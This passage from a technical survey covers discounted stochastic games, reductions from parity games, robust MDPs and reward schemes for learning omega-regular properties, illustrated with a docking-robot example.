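3. In each of Min's states, switch to an action that minimises the expression in Shapley's operator for these values, but keep the current action if it is among the best.

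The algorithm stops when no action changes. Until then, every round lowers the value of at least one state and raises none, so the algorithm never repeats a strategy.

In the docking game, suppose the opponent starts by leaving q at 0.05. The value is then 0.832. Using 0.02 for one step and then going back to 0.05 would give 0.99 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.832) ≈ 0.827, which is lower, so the opponent switches to 0.02. The new value is 0.664. Using 0.05 for one step would now raise it to 0.674, so the algorithm stops.

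Hansen and colleagues prove a bound on the number of rounds. They first show that strategy iteration is at least as fast as value iteration from the same starting values, so its error also shrinks by a factor of γ or better per round. Then they show that a strategy that is still far from optimal must contain some action that is bad enough to keep the error above a certain level. Once the error has fallen below that level, this action can never return. With n states and m actions in total, some action disappears for good every log₁/ᵧ(n²/(1 − γ)) rounds or so, and the algorithm stops after at most

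(m + 1)(1 + log₁/ᵧ(n²/(1 − γ)))

rounds. For 100 states, 200 actions and γ = 0.99, this is about 277,000. If Min controls half of the states and has two actions in each, there are 2⁵⁰ strategies for Min, or about 10¹⁵, so the bound rules out anything like an exhaustive search.

For a fixed discount factor, this makes the algorithm strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and does not depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. It was the first such algorithm for two-player turn-based games. But the bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Hansen and colleagues cite a result by Oliver Friedmann that strategy iteration can take exponentially many rounds when γ is part of the input.

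Value iteration has the same weakness. Both methods are efficient as long as γ stays away from 1, so their efficiency in verification depends on how close to 1 γ has to be.

### From parity games to discounted games

Checking an omega-regular property against an opponent usually leads to a parity game. One can turn a parity game without chance into a discounted game in two steps. Chatterjee and Fijalkow (2011), in *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games*, credit the first step to Marcin Jurdziński and the second to Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson.

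The first step produces a mean-payoff game, in which Max wants a high long-run average reward per step. In a game with n states, we give each state of priority p the reward (−n)ᵖ. Both players have memoryless optimal strategies, so the play eventually repeats a cycle forever. As *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains, the long-run average reward is the average over this cycle.

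Suppose the highest priority p on the cycle is even and greater than 0. The states with priority p contribute at least nᵖ in total. There are at most n − 1 other states, and each contributes at least −nᵖ⁻¹. The sum is therefore at least nᵖ − (n − 1)nᵖ⁻¹ = nᵖ⁻¹, which is positive. If p = 0, every reward is 1, so the sum is again positive. If p is odd, the same calculation with the signs reversed shows that the sum is negative. Max therefore wins the parity game exactly when Max can secure a positive average.

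The second step replaces the average with a discounted sum, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the weights add up to 1. Let W be the largest absolute value of any reward. If we subtract the cycle's average from every reward, the running total of the differences never exceeds 2nW in absolute value, because it returns to the same value after each pass through the cycle. The normalised discounted sum therefore differs from the average by at most 2nW(1 − γ).

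The average over a cycle is a fraction with a denominator of at most n, and two different fractions of this kind are more than 1/n² apart. If we choose

1 − γ = 1/(4n³W),

the difference is at most 1/(2n²), and rounding to the nearest such fraction gives the exact average.

With 10 states and priorities up to 4, W is 10⁴, so 1 − γ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A value just under 1/(2n²W), or 5 × 10⁻⁷, is enough if we only want to know who wins. At 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, value iteration takes about 184 million sweeps to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in the error. That reduction is still too small to identify the winner here, because the rewards go up to 10,000 while the average that decides the winner may be as small as 0.1.

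A computer could still do this for ten states. With 100 states and priorities up to 10, however, W is 10²⁰ and 1 − γ is 2.5 × 10⁻²⁷. Double-precision arithmetic rounds such a γ to 1, and plain value iteration is infeasible.

Solving the parity game directly is a better choice than using the reduction, because parity games have faster known algorithms. *Unique End of Potential Line* (2018) reports that parity games have several quasi-polynomial algorithms, whose running time is n to a power that grows only polylogarithmically. The best algorithms it lists for mean-payoff and discounted games are randomised and subexponential, which is slower.

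### Adding chance

Discounted games reduce in turn to simple stochastic games, in which some moves are random and Max only wants to reach a target. We scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let the game halt with probability 1 − γ at each step. If it halts after a reward of r, Max wins with probability r. Max's probability of winning is then (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the scaled rewards, so the same strategies are optimal in both games.

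*On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) proves that discounted games with chance, mean-payoff games with chance and simple stochastic games all reduce to one another in polynomial time, provided that γ is part of the input. Hansen and colleagues attribute the equivalence between discounted and simple stochastic games to a 2009 paper by Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen.

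The proof needs a discount factor at which every optimal strategy is also optimal for the long-run average. If all probabilities and rewards are fractions whose numerators and denominators are at most M, Gurvich and Miltersen show that it is sufficient to have

1 − γ = 1 / ((n!)² 2²ⁿ⁺³ M^(2n²)).

For the docking robot, with three states and M = 20, this is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. That is far smaller than necessary, since slow already beats fast at γ = 0.995, but the formula has to work for every game of the given size. The formula is good enough for the theory because γ can be written with polynomially many digits, but the resulting γ is useless as a setting for value iteration.

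Chatterjee and Fijalkow avoid the intermediate steps by giving each move of the parity game a small chance of ending the game at once. When this happens, Max wins if the next state has an even priority, and Min wins if the priority is odd. The chance is larger for more important priorities. For each state, the chances of all less important odd states add up to at most two thirds of its own chance, and the same bound holds separately for the less important even states. The chances of all states add up to at most 1/6, so the game usually gets past its opening moves. Max wins the parity game exactly when Max can win the new game with probability at least 1/2. Ordinary discounting corresponds to using the same halting probability for all priorities.

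For any of these turn-based games, deciding whether Max can secure at least a given value is in both NP and coNP, so "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games, and one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all the others.

### Uncertain probabilities as an opponent

The opponent who lowers the robot's chance of success to 0.02 can simply represent uncertainty about that chance. Suppose engineers have tested slow and know only that its success probability lies between 0.02 and 0.05. To guarantee a discounted value across that whole range, they have to assume the worst case, 0.02. The calculation is then the same as before, and the value they can guarantee is 0.66.

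This is a small robust MDP, which is an MDP with a set of possible distributions for each state and action. One can think of "nature" as a second player who picks a distribution from the set each time the agent acts, so algorithms for stochastic games also solve robust MDPs.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) makes the connection precise for omega-regular properties. It assumes that each set is a polytope, given by a list of its corners, and that nature can choose independently for each state and action. After the agent picks action a in state s, the game moves to a new state where nature has one action for each corner. Nature gets the distributions in between by randomising over the corners. For slow, the corners are the distributions with success probabilities 0.02 and 0.05.

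Latha and colleagues also give the reverse reduction, from games to robust models, which shows that the two are equally hard to solve. Both reductions are linear in the size of the model.

The independence assumption can make the result too pessimistic. If the floor's friction affects several actions, nature may pick a slippery floor for one action and a dry floor for another, although a real floor could not be both at once. The computed probability is still a valid lower bound. Nature may also pick a new distribution at every step. This makes no difference for a discounted sum, because nature has a memoryless optimal strategy and gains nothing by changing its choice. For an omega-regular property, however, nature's best choice may depend on the state of the automaton, so an environment that changes over time can be worse than one that is fixed but unknown.

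The problem is much harder when the agent cannot see the full state, for example because it has only a camera. The model is then a robust partially observable MDP. The next table gives the complexity of four questions that Latha and colleagues consider, each about whether the agent has a policy that works against every choice by nature.

| Can the agent ensure the property … | Both see the full state | Only nature sees the full state | Both see only part of it |
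|---|---|---|---|
| on every run? | in NP and coNP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| with probability 1? | in NP and coNP | undecidable (EXPTIME-complete for GF p) | undecidable (open for GF p) |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | in NP and coNP | undecidable, except for safety | undecidable, except for safety |
| with at least a given probability? | in NP and coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

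EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm solves an undecidable problem correctly for every model. When both players see the full state, the first three questions take only quadratic time for GF p and FG p.

Deciding whether some policy can reach a target with at least a given probability is undecidable even for partially observable MDPs whose probabilities are known exactly, so the undecidability does not come from nature's choices. Someone verifying a camera-based policy may still be able to check that policy, but cannot expect a general algorithm for deciding whether a better one exists.

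Discounting does help with partial observation. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, extend the equivalence to rewards. They ask whether the agent can guarantee an expected reward above a given threshold. Under partial observation, this is undecidable for the long-run average, the total reward over an infinite run and the discounted sum. But the discounted value can still be approximated to any precision, since rewards beyond a long enough horizon contribute almost nothing. An exact comparison fails because the value may equal the threshold, and then no approximation is precise enough to decide the question. An engineer who wants to know the discounted value, and only needs three decimals, can ignore this problem.

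Latha and colleagues show that when both players see the full state, robust MDPs with discounted or average rewards are as hard to solve as simple stochastic games. Their reductions preserve the whole distribution of the reward up to a constant factor, so the equivalence also covers risk measures, such as the average over the worst 5% of outcomes.

### When both players move at once

A small example shows why concurrent games are harder than turn-based ones. At each step, a robot either waits or runs for the dock, and at the same moment an opponent with a single net either holds it or throws it. If the robot runs and the opponent holds, the robot docks. If the robot runs and the opponent throws, the robot is lost. If the robot waits and the opponent throws, the net is gone and we count the robot as docked. If the robot waits and the opponent holds, the game returns to the same state.

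A robot that runs with a small probability ε at each step docks with probability at least 1 − ε. If the opponent never throws the net, the robot eventually runs and docks. If the opponent does throw it, the robot is running at that moment with probability at most ε. The value of the undiscounted game is therefore 1, but no policy achieves it, because a robot that never runs never docks if the opponent doesn't throw, and a robot that runs with positive probability at some step might be caught.

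With discounting, the matrix for the starting state is

| | Opponent holds | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Robot runs | 1 | 0 |
| Robot waits | x | 1 |

where x is the value of the state and each entry still has to be multiplied by γ. The value of the matrix is 1/(2 − x), so x = γ/(2 − x), which gives

x = 1 − √(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 the value is 0.9, and the robot should run with probability 1/11. Bringing the value within 0.01 of the undiscounted one requires γ = 0.9999, and the robot should then run with probability 1/101. For γ = 0.98 the value is irrational even though every number in the game is rational, which cannot happen in a turn-based game.

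In larger games, nearly optimal strategies for reaching a target may need doubly exponentially small probabilities, according to results cited by Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*. Writing down such a strategy in the usual way takes exponential space. For long-run averages, nearly optimal strategies may need infinite memory, although discounted values approximate the average value once γ is doubly exponentially close to 1.

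Even so, Asadi and Chatterjee prove that approximating the value for reachability or long-run average reward is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The best earlier algorithms also needed an oracle for NP problems. Deciding whether the value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold is in both NP and coNP, as it is for turn-based games.

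Comparing the value exactly with a threshold appears to be harder. Asadi and Chatterjee show that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. The number may have exponentially many digits, so one cannot simply compute it. They also give an upper bound by reducing both the threshold question and its negation to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For verification, an approximate value is usually enough, since the model's probabilities are themselves estimates.

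### Learning against an opponent

All the algorithms so far need a model. In a turn-based game, a learner can replace Shapley's operator by samples. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it sets

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ opt Q(s′, a′)),

where α is a small step size and "opt" is the maximum over the actions a′ if s′ belongs to Max and the minimum if it belongs to Min. This is Q-learning with an opponent. With step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the values of the discounted game, provided that the learner tries every action of both players infinitely often.

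For verification, that condition means the training simulator has to include everything the opponent can do, and the training has to explore it. If a real attacker has an action that the simulator lacks, the learned values do not account for it.

*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that combines this kind of learning with omega-regular properties. The user supplies a finite model and a property, and the tool runs the product during learning and gives rewards based on the automaton. If there is an opponent, the automaton must be good for games.

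In one example from Hahn and colleagues, a player flees from a pursuer on a small grid. The players take turns choosing a direction, and each move covers one or two squares with equal probability. The pursuer must never enter a certain trap square, while the fleeing player may enter it finitely many times. The fleeing player must also be at least five squares away from the pursuer infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues report that the learned strategy mostly moves away from the pursuer, as expected. The Markov chain it produces is too large to inspect by hand, so they show the strategy as a picture.

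After learning, the tool can pass the strategy to a model checker. Fixing both learned strategies produces a Markov chain, whose satisfaction probability holds only against the opponent from training. To cover every opponent, the check must fix only the agent's strategy, which leaves an MDP where the opponent makes all the choices. The lowest satisfaction probability in this MDP is what the agent can guarantee with that strategy.

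Bozkurt extends discounted rewards for LTL from MDPs to turn-based stochastic games, to maximise the worst-case satisfaction probability. The thesis gives an approximate method for Rabin conditions, a method for parity conditions, and heuristics that speed up learning. One heuristic approximates the parity condition with only three priorities. The case studies include a robotic arm that must keep reaching certain balls while avoiding one controlled by an adversary, and a robot facing an attacker who tampers with its movements undetected.

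Bozkurt acknowledges that controllers designed for the worst case may be conservative. A docking robot that must plan for an opponent who can always make the slow action fail will go fast and risk breaking, even if nobody ever interferes.

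## Discounting as a way to solve the undiscounted property

Under the first position on discounting, the requirement is still the omega-regular property GF dock, and the best policy is still the one with the highest probability of satisfying it. Discounting is used only because Q-learning and similar algorithms rely on it to converge.

Discounting can yield an optimal policy for the undiscounted property even if the discounted values are only approximate. A finite product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and at least one of them is optimal. Let δ be the gap between the best and next best satisfaction probabilities among these policies. If every policy's discounted value is within less than δ/2 of its satisfaction probability, the policy with the highest discounted value is exactly optimal. It is therefore enough to find rewards for which each policy's discounted value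 tends to its satisfaction probability as some parameter tends to 1. A reward of 1 for every accepting transition does not work, because the value then measures how often the run accepts.

### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues published the first such scheme in 2018. It adds a target state to the product. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it jumps to the target with probability 1 − ζ, for some ζ between 0 and 1, and otherwise continues. The agent's only reward is 1 for reaching the target. The simulator can make the random choice, so the learner does not need to know any transition probabilities.

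A run that keeps accepting for ever reaches the target with probability 1, because it survives n accepting transitions with probability only ζⁿ. A run that never accepts never reaches the target. The trouble comes from runs that accept a few times and then stop, since they may jump to the target even though they violate the property. If a policy takes f accepting transitions on average before the run settles in its final component, these jumps add at most (1 − ζ)f to the satisfaction probability. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the policy most likely to reach the target is optimal for the property whenever

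(1 − ζ) f_max < δ,

where f_max is the largest such average over all memoryless policies and starting states.

For example, suppose that slow is unavailable and the robot has to choose between going fast and using an old dock. It always reaches the old dock, but there it breaks with probability 0.001 at each step. The probability of GF dock is 0.9 for fast and 0 for the old dock. If every step taken from a dock counts as accepting, the probability x of getting from the old dock to the target satisfies

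x = (1 − ζ) + 0.999ζx, which gives x = (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.999ζ).

The value of fast is 0.9 for every ζ. At ζ = 0.99 the value of the old dock is 0.91, so the scheme picks the old dock. At ζ = 0.999 the old dock's value is only 0.50, so the scheme picks fast. The choice changes at about ζ = 0.9911. The general condition is stricter and requires ζ > 0.9991 when f_max = 1000 and δ = 0.9.

If some policy satisfies the property with probability 1, every ζ works, because a run is certain to reach the target only if it cannot end up in a component without accepting transitions. This is true of the original docking robot, where slow always succeeds. But with ζ = 0.5, the old dock leads to the target with probability 0.999 and slow with probability 1, so a learner would need very precise estimates to tell them apart.

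Hahn and colleagues observed this problem in an experiment with 41 states and a single decision. The first choice leads through a long chain of accepting transitions into a component with none, and the second leads through a chain without accepting transitions into an accepting component. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ. For small ζ, the learner rated both choices equally and mixed them, so the property held with probability 0.5. As ζ increased, this probability jumped to 1. The estimate for the first choice reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

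### Paying the reward earlier

For ζ = 0.9999, a run that keeps accepting goes through 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it earns any reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2020) removes this delay in two steps.

The first reward scheme gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition and keeps the random jump. Every accepting transition leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ, so the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the target divided by 1 − ζ. The expected total reward therefore ranks policies in the same order as the probability of reaching the target.

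Then they drop the jump and multiply each reward by the probability that the run would still be going. After i accepting transitions this probability is ζⁱ, so a run with n accepting transitions earns

1 + ζ + … + ζⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ).

The ζ-biased reward follows the rule "discount whenever you have earned a reward". Multiplied by 1 − ζ, the value of a run that accepts n times is 1 − ζⁿ. This is 0 if the run never accepts and 1 if it accepts infinitely often. For any finite n above 0, it tends to 0 as ζ tends to 1. Steps that earn no reward are not discounted, so a robot that docks once a day forever has the same value as one that docks every minute.

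Because waiting costs nothing, though, Shapley's operator no longer brings guesses closer together at every step, and Q-learning can fail. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a scheme that discounts every step. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B, and everything after that counts γ_B times as much. In any other state it receives nothing, and everything after that counts γ times as much. They prove that the value of every memoryless policy tends to its satisfaction probability as γ tends to 1, provided that γ_B also tends to 1 and

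(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0.

For instance, one can set γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ).

A loop that accepts once every ten steps shows why the ratio matters. It satisfies the property with probability 1. Its value v at the accepting state consists of the reward there and the value one round later, after nine more steps:

v = 1 − γ_B + γ_B γ⁹ v, which gives v = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ⁹).

With γ_B = 0.99, we get the following values.

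| γ | Value of the loop |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.105 |
| 0.999 | 0.530 |
| 0.9999 | 0.918 |
| 0.99999 | 0.991 |

In the first row the two discounts are equal. If they stay equal as both tend to 1, the value tends to 0.1, the frequency of acceptance. The nine waiting steps together must therefore be discounted much less than the one accepting step. γ_B also cannot stay fixed at 0.99, because a run could then get a high value from a few hundred accepting transitions before failing, as at the old dock.

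Hahn, Perez and colleagues show in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* that optimising the ζ-biased reward by Q-learning with an ordinary discount factor γ gives the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = ζγ. They prefer their own description because it separates the role of ζ, which makes the reward match the property, from that of γ, which only makes the learning algorithm converge. They also acknowledge that a fixed reward with one constant discount factor usually works well in practice, though it is incorrect in general.

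Standard learning software doesn't support state-dependent discounts, but Alur and colleagues give a simple conversion. It applies the larger discount factor γ everywhere and, at accepting states, where the smaller factor γ_B should apply, ends the run with probability 1 − γ_B/γ. With γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99, this probability is about 0.0099. The rewards at accepting states also need a small rescaling.

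### Steps without a discount

Setting γ to exactly 1 and discounting only the accepting states would remove the distortion caused by the waiting steps, and several later papers allow this. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows how this choice can go wrong.

In their example, the agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the agent stays forever in whichever state it reaches. The value of the accepting state solves v = 1 − γ_B + γ_B v, so it is 1. The value w of the other state only has to satisfy w = w, which any number does. If a learner settles on w = 2, it picks the wrong action, and more data will not correct it.

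Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the correct values are the only solution to the Bellman equation if either γ is less than 1, or γ equals 1 and the value is held at 0 in every component where the run can stay forever without accepting. The second condition is simple to impose if those components are known, but a model-free learner does not know where they are, and they change with the policy.

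Careful starting values do not solve the problem. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if all estimates start at 1, undiscounted Q-learning for reachability can never lower any of them. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes* gives an example in which the estimates start at 0 and still become too high. The agent can wait or gamble. A gamble reaches the target with probability 1/2 and a dead end with probability at least 1/4, so the true value is at most 3/4. A run of successful gambles can push the estimate for gambling close to 1. If the agent then waits a few times, the estimate for waiting rises towards the same value. The estimate for waiting can never fall after that, because each update mixes it with the higher of the two estimates. If every accepting transition gives a reward of 1 instead, the estimates almost surely grow without bound.

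### How close to 1 is close enough?

For the docking robot, we can compute the answer. A docked robot accepts at every step, so its value is 1 whatever γ_B is, and the values at the start are the discounted reachability values. If slow works with probability q at each attempt, it has the value γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)), and fast has the value 0.9γ. Slow comes out ahead exactly when

γ > (1 − q/0.9)/(1 − q).

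The threshold for γ is 0.9942 when q = 0.05 and 0.9994 when q = 0.005. If slow works once in a million attempts, γ has to exceed 0.99999988. In general, 1 − γ has to be smaller than about q/9.

A learner with γ = 0.999 therefore finds the best policy if q is 0.05 but misses it if q is 0.005. In the second case, it converges to fast and satisfies GF dock with probability 0.9 instead of 1. More training does not help, because fast maximizes the learner's discounted reward. The threshold on γ depends on q, which the learner does not know.

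The condition on ζ has the same weakness, since both f_max and δ depend on the transition probabilities. ζ must be large enough to give little value to a run that accepts many times and then fails, whereas γ must be large enough not to penalise a run that succeeds late. Because these are different errors, a high value of one parameter does not make up for a low value of the other.

Gurvich and Miltersen's formula for games, which *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes* also cites, can give a safe γ in advance, but this γ is far too close to 1 for any learning algorithm to use. In practice, people choose a large γ and hope it is large enough.

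Even above the threshold, small estimation errors may reverse the ranking. With q = 0.05 and γ = 0.995, slow has the value 0.909 and fast 0.896, so errors of 0.01 can be enough. At γ = 0.9999 the values are 0.998 and 0.900, so the ranking tolerates much larger errors, but learning takes longer.

### Why no fixed reward suits every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that choosing a different discounted reward cannot remove the threshold in general. They consider reward machines, which are finite automata that read the run and emit a reward at each step. A designer who knows the states, actions and labels, but not the transition probabilities, chooses a reward machine and a discount factor. The choice is correct if, for all transition probabilities, every policy that maximises the discounted reward also maximises the probability of reaching a target. For some sets of states and actions,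 no choice of machine and discount factor is correct.

The proof uses a model much like the docking robot. The fast action docks the robot with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. The slow action takes it to a waiting area, from which it docks with probability q at each step. Suppose some reward machine with discount factor γ works for all p and q. Its rewards can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

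1. Let p = 1 and q = 0. Fast always docks and slow never does, so the run that docks at once must earn more than the run that waits for ever. Let W be the return from waiting for ever, and let ε be the difference.
2. Choose a step t so late that all rewards from then on add up to at most ε/2.
3. Raise q slightly above 0, so that the robot is very likely to be still waiting at step t. Up to that step, its run looks the same as waiting for ever, so it earns at most W + ε/2. If q is small enough, the rare runs that leave earlier add at most ε/8 to the expected return.
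4. Lower p slightly below 1, so that fast loses at most ε/4.

Fast now has an expected return of at least W + 3ε/4, and slow has at most W + 5ε/8, so the rewards favour fast. But slow reaches the dock with probability 1, while fast reaches it only with probability p < 1. The reward machine therefore fails for these values of p and q.

The argument does not require the machine to be finite. It applies to any bounded reward that depends on the history, and Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for safety properties.

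This result is compatible with the schemes above because they let the discount factor depend on the environment, while the theorem rules out a single discount factor that works for every environment. In the docking example, a large enough γ works for each q, but any fixed γ fails when q is below about 9(1 − γ). Alur and colleagues restate both schemes as families of reductions, one for each value of the parameter, and point out that the value needed depends on the transition probabilities. The 2018 scheme is also outside the theorem's scope because it adds a target to the MDP and maximises an undiscounted probability.

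The second result of Alur and colleagues does allow changes to the MDP. A sampling-based reduction replaces the MDP with a new one, for example by adding a target reached by a random jump. We can simulate the new MDP using the old simulator, without knowing any transition probabilities. They call such a reduction robust if every policy close enough to optimal in the new problem is nearly optimal in the old one. Robustness matters because learners rarely find the exact optimum.

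Safety properties are difficult here because a tiny change in the model can make a good policy worthless. Suppose a robot is standing on a ledge and must never fall. In the true model, standing still is safe and jumping always ends in a fall. In a slightly different model, the robot falls with probability η at each step while standing still, and a jump lands on safe ground with probability η. The robot will now certainly fall if it stands still forever, so the best policy is to jump at once, which never succeeds in the true model. Alur and colleagues give an example of this form.

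With discounted rewards, by contrast, an optimal policy remains nearly optimal when the probabilities change slightly. This rules out a robust reduction from the ledge problem to discounted rewards. Such a reduction would not depend on the probabilities, so it would change both models in the same way, and the two new MDPs would differ by at most η. For small enough η, the optimal policy in one would be nearly optimal in the other. Translated back to the ledge problem, this would make jumping nearly optimal in the true model, which is false.

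The theorem covers reductions that take at most one real step for each simulated step, and it extends to any bounded number. The paper leaves open whether an unbounded number would help. Such a reduction might be of little use, since a single simulated step could take arbitrarily long.

These results limit the first position, but I do not think they refute it. For any particular finite environment, the discounted method is correct once its parameters are large enough, but checking that they are requires some knowledge of the transition probabilities.

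### What the experiments found

*Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes* compares four ways of rewarding a Q-learner on eleven small problems. The first three are the random jump with a reward at the target, the same jump with a reward at every accepting transition, and the ζ-biased reward. The fourth gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, which is known to be incorrect. Hahn and colleagues did 207,900 training runs with different settings, which took over 100 days of processor time, and used γ = 0.99999 throughout. Lower discount factors gave very similar results.

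The next table gives training times in seconds for six of the problems. Each time is for the fastest setting whose estimated reward was within 5% of the maximum and whose learned policies came within 1% of the best satisfaction probability, as a model checker confirmed.

| Problem | Product states | Jump, reward at target | Jump, reward at each accepting transition | ζ-biased reward | Plain reward of 1 |
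|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| riskReward | 8 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| grid5x5 | 75 | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| frozenLarge | 192 | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| windyStoch | 260 | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| othergrid6 | 352 | 1.17 | 12.77 | 1.70 | 44.58 |
| trafficNtk | 462 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.11 |

Of the eleven problems, the jump with a reward at the target was fastest or tied for fastest in seven, and the ζ-biased reward was fastest in the other four. The plain reward was slowest in ten. Giving a reward at every accepting transition while keeping the jump worked badly, although it was meant to speed up learning. The total reward then varies a lot from run to run, and Q-learning overestimated it by a factor of up to about 3.5.

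A learner in an unknown environment can apply only the first of the two tests, because the second needs a model. With the reward at the target, the fastest setting that passed the first test failed the second in six of the eleven problems, compared with two for the ζ-biased reward. A high estimated reward is therefore poor evidence that a policy is good, even under a correct scheme.

In the riskReward problem, one policy accepts at every step with probability 0.9, and the other accepts at every second step with probability 1. The plain reward favours the first, but the learner ended up with the second, which is the right one. Hahn and colleagues infer that Q-learning had not converged, so this error offset the error in the reward.

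They ran these experiments in Mungojerrie, and the 2021 paper on that tool adds an example readers can check by hand. A gambler starts with 5 units, makes fair bets and wants to reach 7, but quits the second time their wealth falls to 1. Fair bets leave the expected wealth at 5, so no strategy can reach 7 with a probability above 5/7. The learned strategy achieves exactly 5/7 by never letting the wealth fall to 1, and the model checker confirms this.

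The choice of automaton can matter as much as the reward. In another test, Hahn and colleagues used two automata for the property (FG x) ∨ (GF y), on a model with 108 decision nodes in two long chains. The agent enters one of the chains at random. In one chain it sees x for a long time and then only y, and in the other it sees y for a long time and then only x. One automaton encourages the agent to commit to "x for ever" too early. After 2000 episodes, Q-learning with this automaton mostly found policies that succeed with probability 0.5. With the other automaton, it reliably found one that succeeds with probability 1.

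These problems are tiny by current standards, and every learner stored its values in a table. The results show that the schemes can work when someone who already knows the right answer tunes the settings, but they provide little evidence about large neural policies.

### Recent attempts to avoid the threshold

Choosing the parameters is still difficult. In the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) criticizes existing methods that guarantee an optimal policy for LTL because it is unclear how to choose their key parameters in practice and because they need too many samples. Shao develops a Q-learning method intended to need fewer samples.

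Another approach is to raise the discount factor during learning. According to Kazemi and colleagues, the method of Le and colleagues translates the property into an average reward and approximates that with a succession of discounted problems, which gives an optimal policy in the limit. The user does not have to guess the threshold, because the discount factor eventually passes it. But the learner cannot detect when this happens, so a user who stops after a finite time still does not know whether the discount factor was high enough.

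Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, make more limited use of discounting. They consider co-safe properties, such as F dock, which a finite part of a run is enough to satisfy. For these properties, the product gives a plain reachability problem. Xuan and Wang object that the discounted value may be far from the true probability for practical discount factors. However, for any γ between 0 and 1, the discounted value is positive exactly when the true probability is positive.

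Their algorithm uses this fact in three steps. It first learns the current policy's discounted values and marks every state whose estimate is at most some small ε. It then holds the marked states at 0 and learns the undiscounted probabilities for the others, which are now uniquely determined. Finally, it switches to a better action wherever one exists and repeats the steps with the new policy. Under their assumptions, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds with an exactly optimal policy. They test it on a grid world with random movements.

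With this method, a moderate discount factor no longer leads to the wrong policy by itself, but the result is exact only if ε is smaller than every positive discounted value. If slow works once in a million attempts and γ = 0.99, its discounted value is about 0.0001. With ε = 0.001, the algorithm would incorrectly give slow the value 0. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the discounted value to about 0.0099, which makes the same ε safe but slows learning. Xuan and Wang describe this trade-off and leave a quantitative analysis to future work. Choosing ε with confidence again requires knowing how small the transition probabilities can be.

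## Discounting as part of what the property means

With γ = 0.99, the docking robot gets a higher discounted value from going fast (0.89) than from going slow (0.83). Under the first position, this is an error, and the remedy is a larger γ. Under the second, it is the right answer, because whoever wrote the requirement wanted the robot to dock early and chose 0.99 to express how much that matters. We then don't need to find a threshold for γ or know a lower bound on the transition probabilities.

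### Why a late fault might count for less

De Alfaro and colleagues argue from engineering practice that, in a system that runs without end, a potential bug in the far future is less troubling than one today. In an overview of this work, de Alfaro points out that a run satisfies F dock even if the robot docks long after it would have worn out. A run also violates a safety property if the first fault comes long after the system's expected life. Both verdicts depend on a part of the run that will never take place.

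According to De Alfaro and colleagues, discounting also has two mathematical benefits. A small change to the system changes the value of a discounted property only slightly, and an algorithm can compute that value to any desired precision. Without discounting, a small change to the system can change the value a lot. As we saw, a breakdown probability of one in a million per step lowers the probability of GF dock from 1 to 0.

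*Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (2003) raises the same problem for branching-time logic, whose formulas describe the tree of possible futures instead of a single run. If the model is imprecise, a small correction can make a true formula false. The proposed logic therefore assigns every formula a value between 0 and 1 in each state and gives later events less weight.

### Properties as discounted equations

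De Alfaro and colleagues write their properties in a discounted version of the mu-calculus, a language in which a formula is an equation to solve by iteration. The basic operator of the undiscounted version is pre(x), the highest expected value of x that the player can guarantee after one step. The discounted version replaces it with two operators, γ pre(x) and (1 − γ) + γ pre(x).

For reachability, the equation is

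x(s) = 1 if s is in the target, and x(s) = γ pre(x)(s) otherwise.

On a single run that first reaches the target at step k, the solution is γᵏ. For safety, the equation is

x(s) = 0 if s is unsafe, and x(s) = (1 − γ) + γ pre(x)(s) otherwise.

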